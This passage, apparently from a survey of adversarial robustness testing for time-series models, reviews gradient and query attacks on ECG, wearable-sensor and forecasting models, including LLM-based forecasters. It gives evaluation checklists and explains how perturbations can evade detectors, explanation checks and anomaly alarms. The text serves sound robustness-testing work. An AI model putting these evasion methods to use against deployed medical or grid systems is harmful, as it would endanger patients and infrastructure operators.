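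The reply is that programs can check data that no person inspects, and that such checks are common and easy to run. Chen and colleagues describe a cardiologist who alters ECGs to get false claims past an insurer's software. A heartbeat is almost as individual as a fingerprint, so the insurer could catch a swapped ECG by comparing it with the patient's earlier ones. A small perturbation would pass this check because the altered ECG would still resemble them. A detector like the support vector machine is also easy to run, and the owner can add it without retraining the classifier.

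The reply is right about cost but leaves out false alarms. The detection accuracies above come from test sets in which half the series were altered. Suppose a detector is 88% accurate, about the best average for the support vector machine against FGSM, and is wrong equally often on altered and unaltered series. A service that receives a million unaltered ECGs a week would then get 120,000 false alarms. Few owners would keep such a detector running, so an attacker would rarely have to evade one in practice. Exact checks are more useful. For example, comparing the readings that two overlapping windows share raises no false alarms if the system is working properly. Han and colleagues recommend another, which certifies that nobody has altered the data since the device recorded them.

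Whether a change needs to escape notice depends on the checks the system's owner actually runs. If the owner runs none, a tester who allows only inconspicuous changes will overestimate the system's robustness. If the owner does run checks, the tester should apply them at the same alarm thresholds. In either case, the label must still be correct after the change, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the model made an error. Attacks on models designed to raise alarms need separate treatment.

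### A procedure for checking both conditions

1. Write down what the label describes. If it describes the patient or the machine, get it from an independent source where possible, such as a blood test or a repair record. If it describes the recording, someone has to label the altered recording again.

2. Give experts a blind sample. Mix original, altered and naturally noisy series, and show each reader only one version of each recording. At least two experts should label every series. They will sometimes disagree about the originals too, so compare the disagreement on altered series with that baseline. If none of 300 altered series from different recordings has changed its label, the true rate is probably below 1%.

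3. After the labelling, ask the same readers which series look tampered with, and count false accusations as well as correct ones. If they say "noisy" but not "tampered with", record that separately, since it may be all the attacker needs.

4. Train a detector that the attacker has never had access to. Use altered series from one set of recordings for training and from another for testing, and include several attack strengths. Try at least one neural network and one simple detector based on measures of irregularity. Report how many altered series each catches when it flags, say, 1% or 0.1% of honest ones. Then let the attacker adapt to the detector, retrain the detector on the new examples, and report the results of both rounds.

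5. Repeat the test with natural noise. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* notes that noise leads both clinicians and programs to misread ECGs, so some errors would happen without an attacker. Record noise from the same kind of sensor, scale it to the L2 norm of the perturbation, and add it to the same series. If the model makes as many errors with this noise as under attack, its problem is ordinary noise. If the detector flags the noisy series as often as the altered ones, it is detecting noise, and the owner can't use it to identify an attack.

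## Attacking a classifier

An attack on a classifier can fail because the model is robust or because the attack is poor. Poor attacks probably explain, at least in part, several of the published failures against time-series classifiers.

### The first large test

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues knew of only one earlier attack on time-series classification when they published theirs in 2019, and it covered a single simulated data set. They trained a residual network (ResNet), one of the most accurate classifiers of its day, on each of 85 data sets from the UCR archive, and attacked it with FGSM and BIM at ε = 0.1. They reported that FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2% on average and BIM by 56.89%, probably meaning percentage points. On a data set of beef spectrographs, for example, the reported falls of 56.7% and 66.7% match 17 and 20 of the 30 test series. On a data set of Spanish and French hams,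 BIM cut accuracy from 80% to 21%, far below what random guessing between the two countries would achieve.

They then gave the same altered series to a second network, a fully convolutional network (FCN), which they had not attacked directly. Its accuracy fell by 38.2% with the FGSM series and 42.8% with the BIM series. This was a favourable case for transfer, because both networks were trained on the same data, use filters of the same lengths and average over time before classifying.

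The attacks failed on a few data sets. Neither attack lowered accuracy on DiatomSizeReduction, the smallest set in the archive, where the network had overfitted and was already only 30% accurate. The attacks may also have failed there because they didn't use the true labels, and so presumably pushed each series away from the network's own answer. When that answer is already wrong, as it was for 70% of these series, pushing away from it can't lower accuracy and may even correct the error.

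Three of the six data sets hardest to attack are simulated (CBF, Two_Patterns and synthetic_control). Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest that these are hard to attack because people designed their classes to look different, so a change too small to see isn't enough to move a series from one class to another. They didn't test this explanation or their earlier one about short series.

### Classifiers without a gradient

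FGSM and BIM need a gradient, which many good time-series classifiers don't have. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier with DTW doesn't have one to use because a tiny change to a reading usually leaves the nearest neighbour the same. Such methods are still relevant. The attack paper *GENADA* (2026) describes HIVE-COTE 2.0, which combines several classifiers without deep learning, as a strong competitor to neural networks.

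Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, got around the missing gradient with a substitute:

1. They gave the target classifier a set of series and recorded its answers.
2. They trained a small neural network, the student, to give the same answers. This is called distillation.
3. They trained a second network to alter series. It receives a series and the student's gradient, and its loss is β times the size of the change plus a term that falls as the student's answer approaches the chosen wrong class.
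4. They gave the altered series to the original classifier.

In the black-box version, the student learned only from the target's labels, without its probabilities. Once trained, the second network can alter a new series in a single pass, which is fast enough for a small portable device.

The attack had some success on all 42 UCR data sets that Karim and colleagues tried, but it's hard to say how vulnerable the classifiers were. The paper reports the number of successes and not the rate, such as 402 on a set of chlorine concentrations and 3 on a set called Car. The attack also had no fixed limit on how much it could change a series. The mean squared change was 0.269 on the chlorine set and 0.113 on Car, so if the series were z-normalised, a typical reading moved by about 0.5 and 0.3 standard deviations. By comparison, the L∞ limit of 0.1 in the ResNet study allows a mean squared change of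 at most 0.01.

Success also depended on the target class. On the Trace data set, three of the four attacks never succeeded when the target was class 1, but all four sometimes succeeded when it was class 2. The paper also contradicts itself on whether black-box attacks found more adversarial examples against the FCN or the DTW classifier, so it doesn't settle whether classical methods are safer.

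### Transfer between wearable sensors

*Adar* (2019) attacked classifiers that recognise activities such as walking and sitting from motion sensors. Simple attacks cut the accuracy of one neural network from 95.1% to 3.4%, and that of a convolutional network from 93.1% to 16.8%. According to an author's blog post on *Adar*, the first network's input is 561 features computed from each window of the signal, and the attack altered these features directly. The convolutional network's input is the signal itself, so the two results involve different attackers. Someone who controls a sensor can choose the signal but can't produce every combination of features, since no recording has, for example, a mean above its maximum. The 3.4% may therefore include inputs that no sensor could produce.

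Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, measured how well such attacks transfer between models, users, body positions and data sets. To test transfer between models, they again altered features, scaled to run from −1 to 1. The budget of 0.5 let each feature move by up to a quarter of its range, compared with about 3% for the usual image budget. On the UCI data set of phone recordings, BIM examples made on a neural network fooled a support vector classifier 85% of the time and a random forest 90% of the time. When the attack had to produce the label "sitting", the rates were 35% and 42%.

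In that test, the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) fooled the substitute network it was made on every time, but the support vector classifier only 8% of the time. C&W keeps its changes as small as possible, and a series that barely crosses one model's decision boundary often doesn't cross another's.

In the test of transfer between users, two models were each trained on data from a different half of the participants. Untargeted attacks, for which any wrong label is a success, transferred well from one model to the other, but targeted attacks failed to transfer. The table gives the highest success rates for the other two kinds of transfer, which were tested on raw signals with budgets from 0.1 to 0.9.

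| Attack made on | Attack tried on | Second model's accuracy on the first model's data, unaltered | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist sensor | Chest sensor | 23.6% | over 90% | 80% |
| Ankle sensor | Wrist sensor | 19.9% | 98% | 0% |
| Chest sensor | Ankle sensor | 18.8% | 40% | almost 0% |
| UCI phone data | MHEALTH sensor data | – | 40% | 0% |
| Daily Log phone and watch data | UCI phone data | – | 83% | 12% |

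The body-position results don't fit the paper's definition of success, which is the share of altered series that the second model gets wrong. The ankle model misclassified 81% of the chest recordings before any attack, so the attack's success rate should start near 81%, yet the highest rate is 40%. The reported rates must measure something else, perhaps only the predictions that the attack changed. The test is also unrealistic because the ankle model received whole chest recordings. Someone attacking an ankle device would compute a perturbation on a substitute model and add it to the ankle signal.

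The higher rates between data sets came at the largest budget, which lets a reading move by 45% of the range. At a budget of 0.1, no attack made on the UCI data fooled the MHEALTH model more than 0.2% of the time. Sah and Ghasemzadeh don't compare the large perturbations with random noise of the same size, so some of the success may come from simply ruining the signal. The journal version, *Adversarial Transferability in Embedded Sensor Systems* (2024), still gives an overall range of 0% to 80% for targeted attacks.

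### Changing the label but not the explanation

Some systems come with an explainer, a program that highlights the readings that mattered most for the label. An operator may take an odd explanation as a warning. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack, TSEF, that defeats this check. The attacker knows both the classifier and the explainer, and tries to produce a chosen wrong label while keeping the explanation focused on the same readings as before the attack.

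TSEF first looks for short stretches of the series whose removal would move both outputs towards these goals. It then strengthens or weakens individual frequencies within those stretches and scales the result to fit the budget, which was a tenth of each series's range of values. For a series that spans five standard deviations, this is 0.5 standard deviations, or five times the budget in the ResNet study.

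The table shows how often PGD and TSEF produced the chosen label, and how well the explanation then matched a reference (1 is a perfect match). The explainer is TIMEX++, and the first three data sets are simulated. The last column gives the match after random noise, which rarely produced the chosen label.

| Data set | PGD, label | PGD, match | TSEF, label | TSEF, match | Noise, match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
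| LowVar | 84.6% | 0.258 | 84.8% | 0.845 | 0.786 |
| SeqComb-UV | 50.2% | 0.465 | 56.8% | 0.577 | 0.471 |
| SeqComb-MV | 74.5% | 0.484 | 78.9% | 0.661 | 0.452 |
| ECG | 94.6% | 0.639 | 95.1% | 0.713 | 0.636 |
| PAM (activities) | 59.7% | 0.696 | 61.4% | 0.876 | – |
| Epilepsy | 19.1% | 0.658 | 19.9% | 0.912 | – |

On LowVar, PGD severely distorts the explanation while TSEF preserves it, as Wang and colleagues argue. But on the next three data sets, the explanation after PGD matches the reference about as well as it does after harmless noise, so an operator monitoring explanations would have seen little sign of even a plain PGD attack. This strengthens their main conclusion, that a stable explanation is poor evidence of a correct label, but also means an attacker may not need TSEF.

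For PAM and Epilepsy, the reference is the explanation of the unaltered series, and the explanations under TSEF stay much closer to it than those under PGD. In practice, though, an operator has no unaltered series for comparison, and Wang and colleagues didn't test whether people would find either attack's explanations suspicious.

### Results in the wrong order

An attacker who knows the model can do anything that an attacker without this knowledge can do, and extra steps or a larger budget only add options. Attacks should therefore do more damage as knowledge, steps and budget increase. If they don't, the stronger attack is probably flawed.

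Kroll (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification*, a bachelor's thesis, provides several examples. It tests three self-supervised classifiers, in which a network first learns to encode series without labels and a support vector machine then learns to label the encodings. Kroll ran five attacks on 128 UCR data sets with an L∞ budget of 0.1. The table shows the average share of accuracy lost:

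| Classifier | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Strongest transfer of PGD | Differential evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series2Vec | 10.8% | 21.3% | 27.7% | 14.9% | 29.1% |
| TS-TCC | 12.0% | 8.6% | 20.1% | 20.7% | 10.6% |
| TS2Vec | 7.4% | 7.4% | 7.3% | 8.0% | 6.9% |

Differential evolution, a black-box method, repeatedly combines candidate perturbations and keeps those that change the most predictions on a sample of series. It then adds the single best one to every test series. On Series2Vec this did slightly more damage than PGD, which uses the model's gradients and computes a separate perturbation for each series. PGD could have done equally well by adding the perturbation that differential evolution found to every series.

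BIM was weaker than FGSM on TS-TCC, although the thesis claims that it was at least as strong on all three models. Perturbations made with substitute models also worked as well as those from the model's own gradient, even though the substitutes were trained on less than a fifth as much data. Some attacks also beat PGD. The gaps are too small to be statistically significant, but PGD should have been clearly stronger.

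Kroll suspects that the gradients of TS-TCC are misleading, but takes the low losses of TS2Vec as a sign of real robustness. There are reasons to doubt that TS2Vec is as robust as it appears. Attacks that take ten or a hundred gradient steps should be stronger than an attack that takes one, but the three gradient attacks were equally weak on TS2Vec. The thesis also doesn't explain how the attacks obtain a gradient through the support vector machine. TS2Vec may well be more robust than the other two, but the 8% loss is only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve.

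### Gradient masking

A model masks its gradient when the gradient is zero or misleading even though harmful perturbations exist. Kroll uses the term "obfuscated gradients", which comes from a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner.

The fault detector from the first section shows how this happens. It computes a weighted sum of three readings, and FGSM with a budget of 0.1 flipped its answer for (0.5, 0.3, 0.4). If the system rounds every reading to one decimal place before computing the sum, a tiny change to a reading no longer changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. FGSM then returns the series unchanged, and the tester records the model as robust. But the altered readings from before, (0.4, 0.4, 0.3), are unchanged by the rounding and still flip the answer.

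The attacker can compute the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, then check the result on the real system. Very confident networks can cause the same problem, because the loss on a correct answer may be so close to zero that the computer rounds it and its gradient to zero. Computing the loss from the network's raw scores instead of its probabilities usually fixes this.

An architecture can also make gradient-based attacks less effective. Zhang and colleagues found that the forecaster TimeMoE resists PGD, and they think its gating, which sends each input through only part of the network, disrupts the gradient. They count this as a possible source of robustness, but if they are right about the cause, the result is more a reason to distrust the PGD test than evidence that TimeMoE is robust. Another forecaster, UniTS, resisted black-box attacks as well as PGD, which is stronger evidence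 of robustness.

One-step attacks can fail without any gradient masking, because their direction is right only near the original series and a large step overshoots. On FordA, a set of engine-noise recordings, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found that raising the budget let BIM bring accuracy close to zero, while FGSM, a one-step attack, stopped working at large budgets. The difference is even clearer in the targeted attacks that Sah and Ghasemzadeh ran on the UCI data, attacking the model itself to produce the label "sitting". When they raised the budget from 0.1 to 0.9, BIM's success rate rose from 65% to almost 100%, and FGSM's fell from 9% to below 1%.

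One way to check an attack is to run it with a budget large enough to turn any series into one from another class. Accuracy must then fall to zero, so if it stays high, the attack is not working properly.

Finally, a test can overstate a defended model's robustness if the attack ignores the defence. If the owner adds a filter in front of the classifier and the tester reuses perturbations made without the filter, most of them may fail because the filter removes them. An adaptive attack takes the filter into account when computing its perturbations. Detectors also need to be tested with adaptive attacks. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues warned in 2019 that most detectors fail against attacks designed to fool them.

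### A sequence of attacks for a credible test

According to *GENADA*, FGSM, its iterative version and PGD are still the standard baselines for time-series classifiers. They're a reasonable start, but a test that ends there can miss all the problems above. A fuller sequence looks like this:

1. *Random noise.* Add noise at the full budget to each series, several times. Any later attack that does no better than this isn't working.
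2. *FGSM.* This takes seconds. If accuracy doesn't move, check whether the gradient is zero before going on.
3. *PGD with many steps and several random starts.* Compute the gradient through all preprocessing, and make the steps large enough to cross the whole allowed range. Keep doubling the number of steps until accuracy stops falling.
4. *A second gradient attack, aimed at each wrong class in turn.* AutoPGD, which *ReLATE+* (2025) lists among its attacks on time-series classifiers, adjusts its own step size and so avoids one common mistake. Belkhouja and Doppa argue that targeted attacks expose a model's weaknesses better than untargeted ones. That holds only if the tester tries more than one target, as the results on Trace show.
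5. *An attack that minimises the change.* DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner look for the smallest perturbation that works on each series. This shows how many series sit just outside the budget. Don't use these perturbations for the transfer test, where they do badly.
6. *Transfer.* Make perturbations on a separately trained copy and on a different architecture, such as a ResNet, and add them to the target's own input. For a classifier without a gradient, train a student on its answers first.
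7. *An attack that uses only the model's answers.* The Boundary Attack starts from a series that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original for as long as the answer stays wrong. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* points out that many black-box attacks need such feedback from the model. A real attacker may not get it, but the tester does. If this step or the previous one breaks series that PGD couldn't, go back and fix PGD.
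8. *An adaptive attack.* If the model has a defence, write an attack for that defence, and have someone other than its designer do it.
9. *A range of budgets.* Repeat the strongest attacks from a very small budget up to one at which accuracy has to reach zero, and plot the curve.

A series counts as robust only if the model classifies the original correctly and every attack within the budget fails. Before counting an attack as a success, evaluators should run the altered series through the complete system and check that it respects the budget, as in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*. They should also report the accuracy that remains after each step, so that readers can see whether the last attacks were still producing new errors.

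## Attacking a forecaster or an anomaly detector

A tester who attacks a classifier knows the correct label, but when someone attacks a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand, the true value isn't known until tomorrow. The attacker therefore needs a target other than the true value. The forecast would have been slightly wrong even without the attack, so the tester has to measure how much worse it became instead of counting wrong labels. Anomaly detectors do give a yes-or-no answer, but hiding a fault and setting off a false alarm require opposite changes to the input.

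### What the attacker aims at

The first attacks on forecasters kept FGSM and BIM and only replaced the classification loss with the mean squared error, as *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* recounts. Zhang and colleagues, whose study of foundation models came up earlier, write the objective in a general form:

δ* = argmax σ · L(f(x + δ), y), over all permitted δ.

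Here f is the forecaster, L measures the error, and y is a reference series. The attack pushes the forecast away from y when σ = +1 (untargeted) and pulls it towards y when σ = −1 (targeted).

In an untargeted attack, y is usually the model's own clean forecast, because the attacker doesn't have the true future. But moving a forecast doesn't always make it worse. Suppose the model forecasts a load of 50 kW and the true load is 60 kW. An attack that lowers the forecast to 42 kW raises the error from 10 to 18 kW, while one that raises it to 58 kW cuts the error to 2 kW. The attacker can't tell beforehand which will happen. If the model errs equally often in both directions, moving the forecast by m adds m² to the mean squared error on average, so moves much smaller than the usual error do little harm.

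In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the false forecast. Zhang and colleagues build it from the clean forecast x̂:

y_τ = a · x̂_τ + c(τ), where τ counts the steps into the future.

- *Scaled:* a is 0.5 or 2, for instance, and c is 0.
- *Flipped:* a is −1 and c is 0, so rises become falls. This only makes sense for values centred on zero, since it would turn a raw load of 50 kW into −50 kW.
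- *Drifting:* a is 1 and c(τ) = b · τ. With b = 1, a forecast of (50, 52, 54) becomes (51, 54, 57).
- *Locally offset:* a is 1 and c differs from 0 only at certain steps.

A slow drift is probably the most useful of these to a real attacker because every value stays plausible. *Fre-CW* (2025) also attacks towards a target but computes the loss in the frequency domain.

### Measuring the damage

Zhang and colleagues score an untargeted attack by the relative increase in error:

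RED = (E_attacked − E_clean) / (E_clean + a tiny constant).

A score of 1 means that the attack doubled the error. For a targeted attack, E is the distance to the target and the numerator is reversed. A score of 1 is then a perfect hit, 0 means no effect, and a negative score means that the forecast ended up further from the target than before. (Their printed algorithm uses the clean forecast as the reference for untargeted scores too, which would make E_clean zero. They presumably scored against the true values.)

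Dividing the increase in error by the clean error makes accurate models look fragile. If an attack adds 5 kW to the error of two models, the ratio is 10 for a model whose clean error was 0.5 kW and 1 for a model whose clean error was 5 kW, although the first model is still much more accurate.

The same thing happens in the published results. Zhang and colleagues measure error as the total absolute error divided by the total of the true values. The forecaster TimesFM had a clean error of 0.02 on daily US births and an RED of about 30, which implies an error of roughly 0.6 under attack. On a set of cloud-computing data, the clean error was 0.91 and the RED about 15, which implies an error of about 14 under attack. The attack on births was twice as effective by RED, but it left an error about one-twentieth as large.

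Zhang and colleagues warn about this problem and also plot absolute errors. They suspect the problem explains two of their side results. Short-range forecasts mostly looked more vulnerable than long-range ones, and a 500-million-parameter TimesFM looked more robust than the 200-million version. In both cases, the apparently robust forecasts were less accurate before the attack.

### Attacking a range of possible futures

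Many forecasters output a probability distribution instead of a single prediction. Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) were the first to attack this kind, in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*. The model they attacked predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for the next value, draws a random value from that distribution, and feeds it back in to predict the following value. Each run produces one possible future. The user computes a statistic χ from thousands of runs, such as the average price in ten days or the chance that the price reaches a certain level.

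The attack minimises

‖δ‖ + c · (distance between the average of χ and the target t),

and the attacker tries several values of c to find one that keeps δ within the budget. The difficulty is computing a gradient through random draws. Dang-Nhu and colleagues write each draw as μ + η · s, where η is random noise that doesn't depend on the input. Once they hold η fixed, each simulated future is an ordinary function of the input, with an ordinary gradient. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) uses essentially the same objective.

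They measured each change relative to the value it altered and took the L2 norm of the results. A norm of 0.016 was enough to make a stock-trading strategy lose money. That corresponds to changing one price by 1.6%, or 100 prices by 0.16% each. However, they set the targets by reversing the true future returns, so the attacker in this test knew future prices and could have traded on them instead.

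The electricity test doesn't have this problem, because its target was 50% above or below the model's own forecast. With a perturbation norm of 1.0, the attack lowered the forecast for a chosen hour by at least 20% in about 70% of cases. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 168 input readings, changes each by about 7.7%.

### Attacking one series through others

Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, asked whether an attacker can change the forecast of a series without touching its history. The attacker might be a trader who moves the prices of related stocks. The forecaster predicts ten series jointly, and the attacker may alter at most κ of the others. The first version of the attack has three steps:

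1. Run PGD on all the series.
2. Undo the changes to the series whose forecast is the target.
3. Keep the changes to the κ other series that changed most, and undo the rest.

The second version learns a probability distribution over which series to alter and how, then draws perturbations from it. The table gives the undefended model's weighted quantile loss, an error measure for probabilistic forecasts.

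| Series altered (κ) | Electricity, PGD version | Electricity, random version | Traffic, PGD version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.285 | 0.291 | 0.228 |
| 1 | 0.341 | 0.436 | 0.219 |
| 3 | 0.456 | 0.725 | 0.215 |
| 5 | 0.577 | 0.914 | 0.277 |
| 9 | 0.828 | 1.032 | 0.464 |

On the electricity data, altering a single other series raised the loss by 20%, and altering five doubled it. The random version did more damage, but κ limits it only on average, so a single draw can alter more series than the PGD version is allowed to.

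On the traffic data, altering one or three series slightly improved the forecast. This may be because PGD optimises all the changes together, including those to the target series, and the attack then discards most of them. Choosing the κ series first and then running PGD again on those alone should work better.

The attacker also needs a model of how the series interact. When Liu and colleagues altered one series using a forecaster trained on single series, the joint model's loss rose from 0.288 to 0.322. When they used the joint model's own gradients, the loss rose to 0.390. Securing only the most important sensor therefore doesn't protect its forecast, though an attacker who knows only one other sensor can do much less damage.

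### Six foundation models

Zhang and colleagues tested six pretrained forecasters on eight data sets, which cover road traffic, cloud computing, electricity, transformers, sales, weather, solar power and births. Each model took 128 values as input. The white-box attack was PGD with 300 steps.

The main black-box attack was SimBA, which needs only the model's forecasts. It picks a direction from a fixed list. One such direction might raise a stretch of readings and lower the next. It changes the input by a small step in that direction and keeps the change if the forecast gets worse. If not, it tries the opposite step, and if that fails, it moves to the next direction.

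The table shows RED for untargeted attacks, averaged over the eight data sets, with the lowest and highest results in brackets. Each result is itself an average over several large budgets.

| Model | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 33.1 (14.6 to 48.8) | 2.24 (0.96 to 3.99) |
| TimeMoE | 0.31 (0.04 to 0.81) | 0.77 (0.37 to 1.60) |
| UniTS | 0.47 (0.06 to 1.46) | 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.23) |
| Moirai | 0.92 (0.31 to 1.63) | 0.40 (0.06 to 0.72) |
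| Chronos | not tested | 0.43 (0.05 to 1.11) |
| TabPFN-TS | not tested | 1.35 (0.52 to 2.50) |

TimesFM is by far the most vulnerable. On the electricity data, the four models tested with PGD had almost the same clean error (0.27 or 0.28), but TimesFM's RED was 27 and the others' were between 0.18 and 0.31, so dividing by a small clean error doesn't explain the difference.

Errors this large are also less useful to an attacker because they are easy to detect. On the solar data, an RED of 49 implies an average error of about 18 times the average output. A simple check that rejects forecasts above the panels' capacity would catch most such forecasts, so an attacker who wants the owner to act on the forecast has to keep the error much smaller.

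Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort values into bins, which blocks the gradient that attacks usually use. They were therefore tested only with the weaker kind of attack, so their scores aren't comparable with those in the PGD column. Testing them on perturbations made for another forecaster would have helped to fill this gap.

### Why TimeMoE looks robust

TimeMoE has the best average of the four models tested under PGD, but ranks fourth of six under SimBA. SimBA did more damage to TimeMoE than PGD did on all eight data sets, from 1.6 times as much on the traffic data to ten times as much on the weather data.

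A white-box attack shouldn't do less damage than a black-box one, so the likeliest explanation is gradient masking, as described in the previous section. (The printed SimBA update doesn't enforce the budget, so part of the gap could come from larger changes.)

SimBA also beat PGD in targeted attacks on TimeMoE, for all five targets that changed the whole forecast. When the target was half the clean forecast, SimBA closed 60% of the gap, while PGD left the forecast further from the target than before. An untargeted attack that uses the clean forecast as its reference starts with a zero gradient, but targeted attacks don't have this problem, so these results suggest that PGD did worse because of the gradient itself.

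A tester could check this by starting PGD from SimBA's perturbation or by estimating the gradient from queries. Zhang and colleagues tried the second approach with an attack called ZOO and found it the weakest of the attacks they tested. ZOO's failure is not evidence of robustness, because it had only 500 queries. Estimating the slope for all 128 readings takes at least 129 of them, so ZOO could move each reading only a few steps of 0.05.

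### Where forecasts are sensitive, and how well an attacker can steer them

For each input window, Zhang and colleagues also found the 25 readings with the largest gradients. These were mostly the latest ones before the forecast, which are the ones an attacker at a live sensor controls. Sensitivity to them isn't a defect in itself, because a good forecast of the next hour should depend heavily on the last hour. Moirai was also sensitive at certain fixed positions, perhaps because it reads the series in blocks. For TimeMoE, the gradient ranking may also be unreliable, because it uses the same gradients as PGD.

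The paper's claim that small perturbations can reliably steer forecasts holds for only some models. The PGD attack closed 58% to 80% of the gap to the five whole-forecast targets on TimesFM, and 32% to 64% on Moirai. On UniTS, the gap widened for three of the five targets. SimBA barely moved Chronos's forecasts towards any target.

The attacker can always change nothing, which scores 0, so a competent attack never scores below 0. A negative score, such as the −0.76 for UniTS with a halved forecast, therefore shows that the attack went wrong and is little evidence about the model. The same applies to the finding that raising the budget sometimes made targeted attacks less accurate.

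Zhang and colleagues also conclude that it's harder to change part of a forecast than all of it. The scores for partial changes fall as low as −6.2, but the clean error again inflates the ratio. If the target differs from the clean forecast in only a quarter of the steps, the starting distance is small, so any disturbance in the other steps is large by comparison. The conclusion may still be right, but absolute distances would be better evidence for it.

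### Language models as forecasters

Some forecasters write the series out as digits and let a language model continue it. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) attacked such forecasters built on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMa 2 and Mistral. It also attacked TimeLLM, which adapts a language model to time series, and TimeGPT, a model pretrained from scratch on time series. The attacker can only send queries, and can change each reading by 2% of the data set's mean. The attack tries to push the forecast toward random noise with the same mean and spread as the input.

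The attack adds a small random signal θ to the input and measures how much this changes the distance d between the forecast and the target. It then estimates the gradient as

g = (d with θ − d without θ) / θ

and changes each reading by the full budget according to the sign of g. The top of this fraction is a single number, so every sign in g is either the sign of θ or its opposite. As printed, then, the attack adds a random pattern of rises and falls or its mirror image, and the queries only decide which of the two. The printed sign even points away from the target. Averaging over many random signals would give a real gradient estimate, but the paper doesn't describe this step.

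The results are correspondingly uneven. The table shows some of the mean squared errors:

| Data and forecaster | Unaltered | Random noise of the same size | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates, TimeGPT | 0.256 | 0.329 | 0.578 |
| Istanbul traffic, GPT-4 | 0.805 | 0.883 | 1.417 |
| Istanbul traffic, TimeGPT | 1.890 | 1.848 | 1.918 |
| Transformers (ETTh1), TimeGPT | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.060 |
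| Transformers (ETTh1), TimeLLM | 0.089 | 0.102 | 0.099 |

The paper says the attack did significantly more damage than noise for all models and data sets. The first two rows support this, but in the last row noise did slightly more damage than the attack. The exchange-rate result is less surprising than it looks, because 2% is more than most major currencies move in a day. Overall, some of these forecasters were sensitive to small changes on some data sets, and a better query attack would probably have done more harm.

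The language models in this test are now several generations old, but the attack is still in use. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) treats it as a threat to TimeGPT, TimesFM and TimeLLM when someone tampers with an electricity meter. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) proposes a detector for altered inputs to such forecasters.

### Faults that nobody designed

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, tested 21 forecasters on simulated equipment faults instead of attacks. They used six data sets, five levels of difficulty and four kinds of fault:

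1. A short shock, such as a spike, that also shifts or stretches in time.
2. A shock that hits several series at once but breaks their usual relationship.
3. A change in trend, seasonality and noise, with readings missing around the change.
4. A sensor fault that spreads to other series.

The faults fall in the stretches of the input that matter most for the forecast. The score compares the forecast from the faulty input with the unaltered future values.

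No model's median error rose by more than 18% under either of the first two faults. The other two caused every case in which the error rose at least tenfold. The table shows some of the overall results:

| Model | Clean error (rank) | Mean ratio of faulty to clean error | Robustness rank by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.516 (2) | 555 | 18 |
| Chronos | 0.613 (11) | 513 | 17 |
| Moirai | 0.682 (13) | 366 | 10 |
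| iTransformer | 0.529 (3) | 272 | 21 |
| Repeat the last value | 1.238 (21) | 106 | 4 |
| GRU | 0.680 (12) | 1.14 | 3 |
| LSTM | 0.733 (14) | 1.07 | 2 |

Zhao and colleagues describe the three foundation models (TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai) as the most accurate on clean data and the most fragile, but only TimesFM was near the top on clean data. All three were the worst by mean ratio and by absolute error under faults. By the median, however, iTransformer came last and Moirai was in the middle, so a few extreme cases account for much of the foundation models' poor results.

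The faults were large enough to raise the mean squared error of repeating the last value to 129.5. If the data have a standard deviation of 1, as is usual for these data sets, the last reading was typically off by about 11 standard deviations, far more than the budgets in attack tests allow. Faults this large may also explain why the two old recurrent networks, GRU and LSTM, did so well. Their internal signals stay between −1 and 1, so a huge input can't produce a huge forecast.

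Zhao and colleagues illustrate the third fault with a power grid that enters emergency operation, which is a real change in the grid. But the correct answer in the test is still how the series would have continued without the emergency, so a model that detects the new trend and continues it scores badly, although it would be right in practice.

If a fault that an attacker can imitate, such as a frozen sensor or a block of missing readings, ruins the forecast, an attacker can ruin it without knowing anything about the model. But passing a fault test is no evidence that a model can resist an attacker who searches for the worst change. TimesFM's median error rose by only 8% under the first kind of fault, while PGD multiplied its error by 15 or more on every data set. Models also rank differently under faults than under attacks. Chronos held up fairly well against SimBA but was among the worst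 in *TS-Fault*.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

Many anomaly detectors forecast each reading from the previous ones and raise an alarm when the error exceeds a threshold. An attacker has to increase that error to set off a false alarm and reduce it to hide a fault.

Suppose a detector predicts each reading as the average of the previous two and raises an alarm if the prediction is off by more than 0.5. An attacker can change each reading by up to 0.2. The normal readings (10.0, 10.2, 10.4) give an error of 0.3. Changing them to (9.8, 10.0, 10.6) raises the error to 0.7 and sets off a false alarm.

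Now suppose a fault makes the third reading 11.0, which gives an error of 0.9. The attacker can hide this by changing the readings to (10.2, 10.4, 10.8), which reduces the error to exactly 0.5. But if the next reading is 11.5, the attacker would need to raise the third reading to hide it, and has already had to lower that reading. The best change to the new reading still leaves an error of 0.7, which sets off the alarm. To hide a fault, the attacker must keep every error small for as long as the fault lasts, whereas one large error is enough to cause a false alarm.

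*Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tariq, Le and Woo, 2022) lists both goals, but its experiments use untargeted FGSM and PGD with a budget of 0.1 standard deviations. These attacks increase the error everywhere, so they mostly cause false alarms. The table gives F1 scores for two of the three detectors. The last column shows results for perturbations computed on a simpler substitute model.

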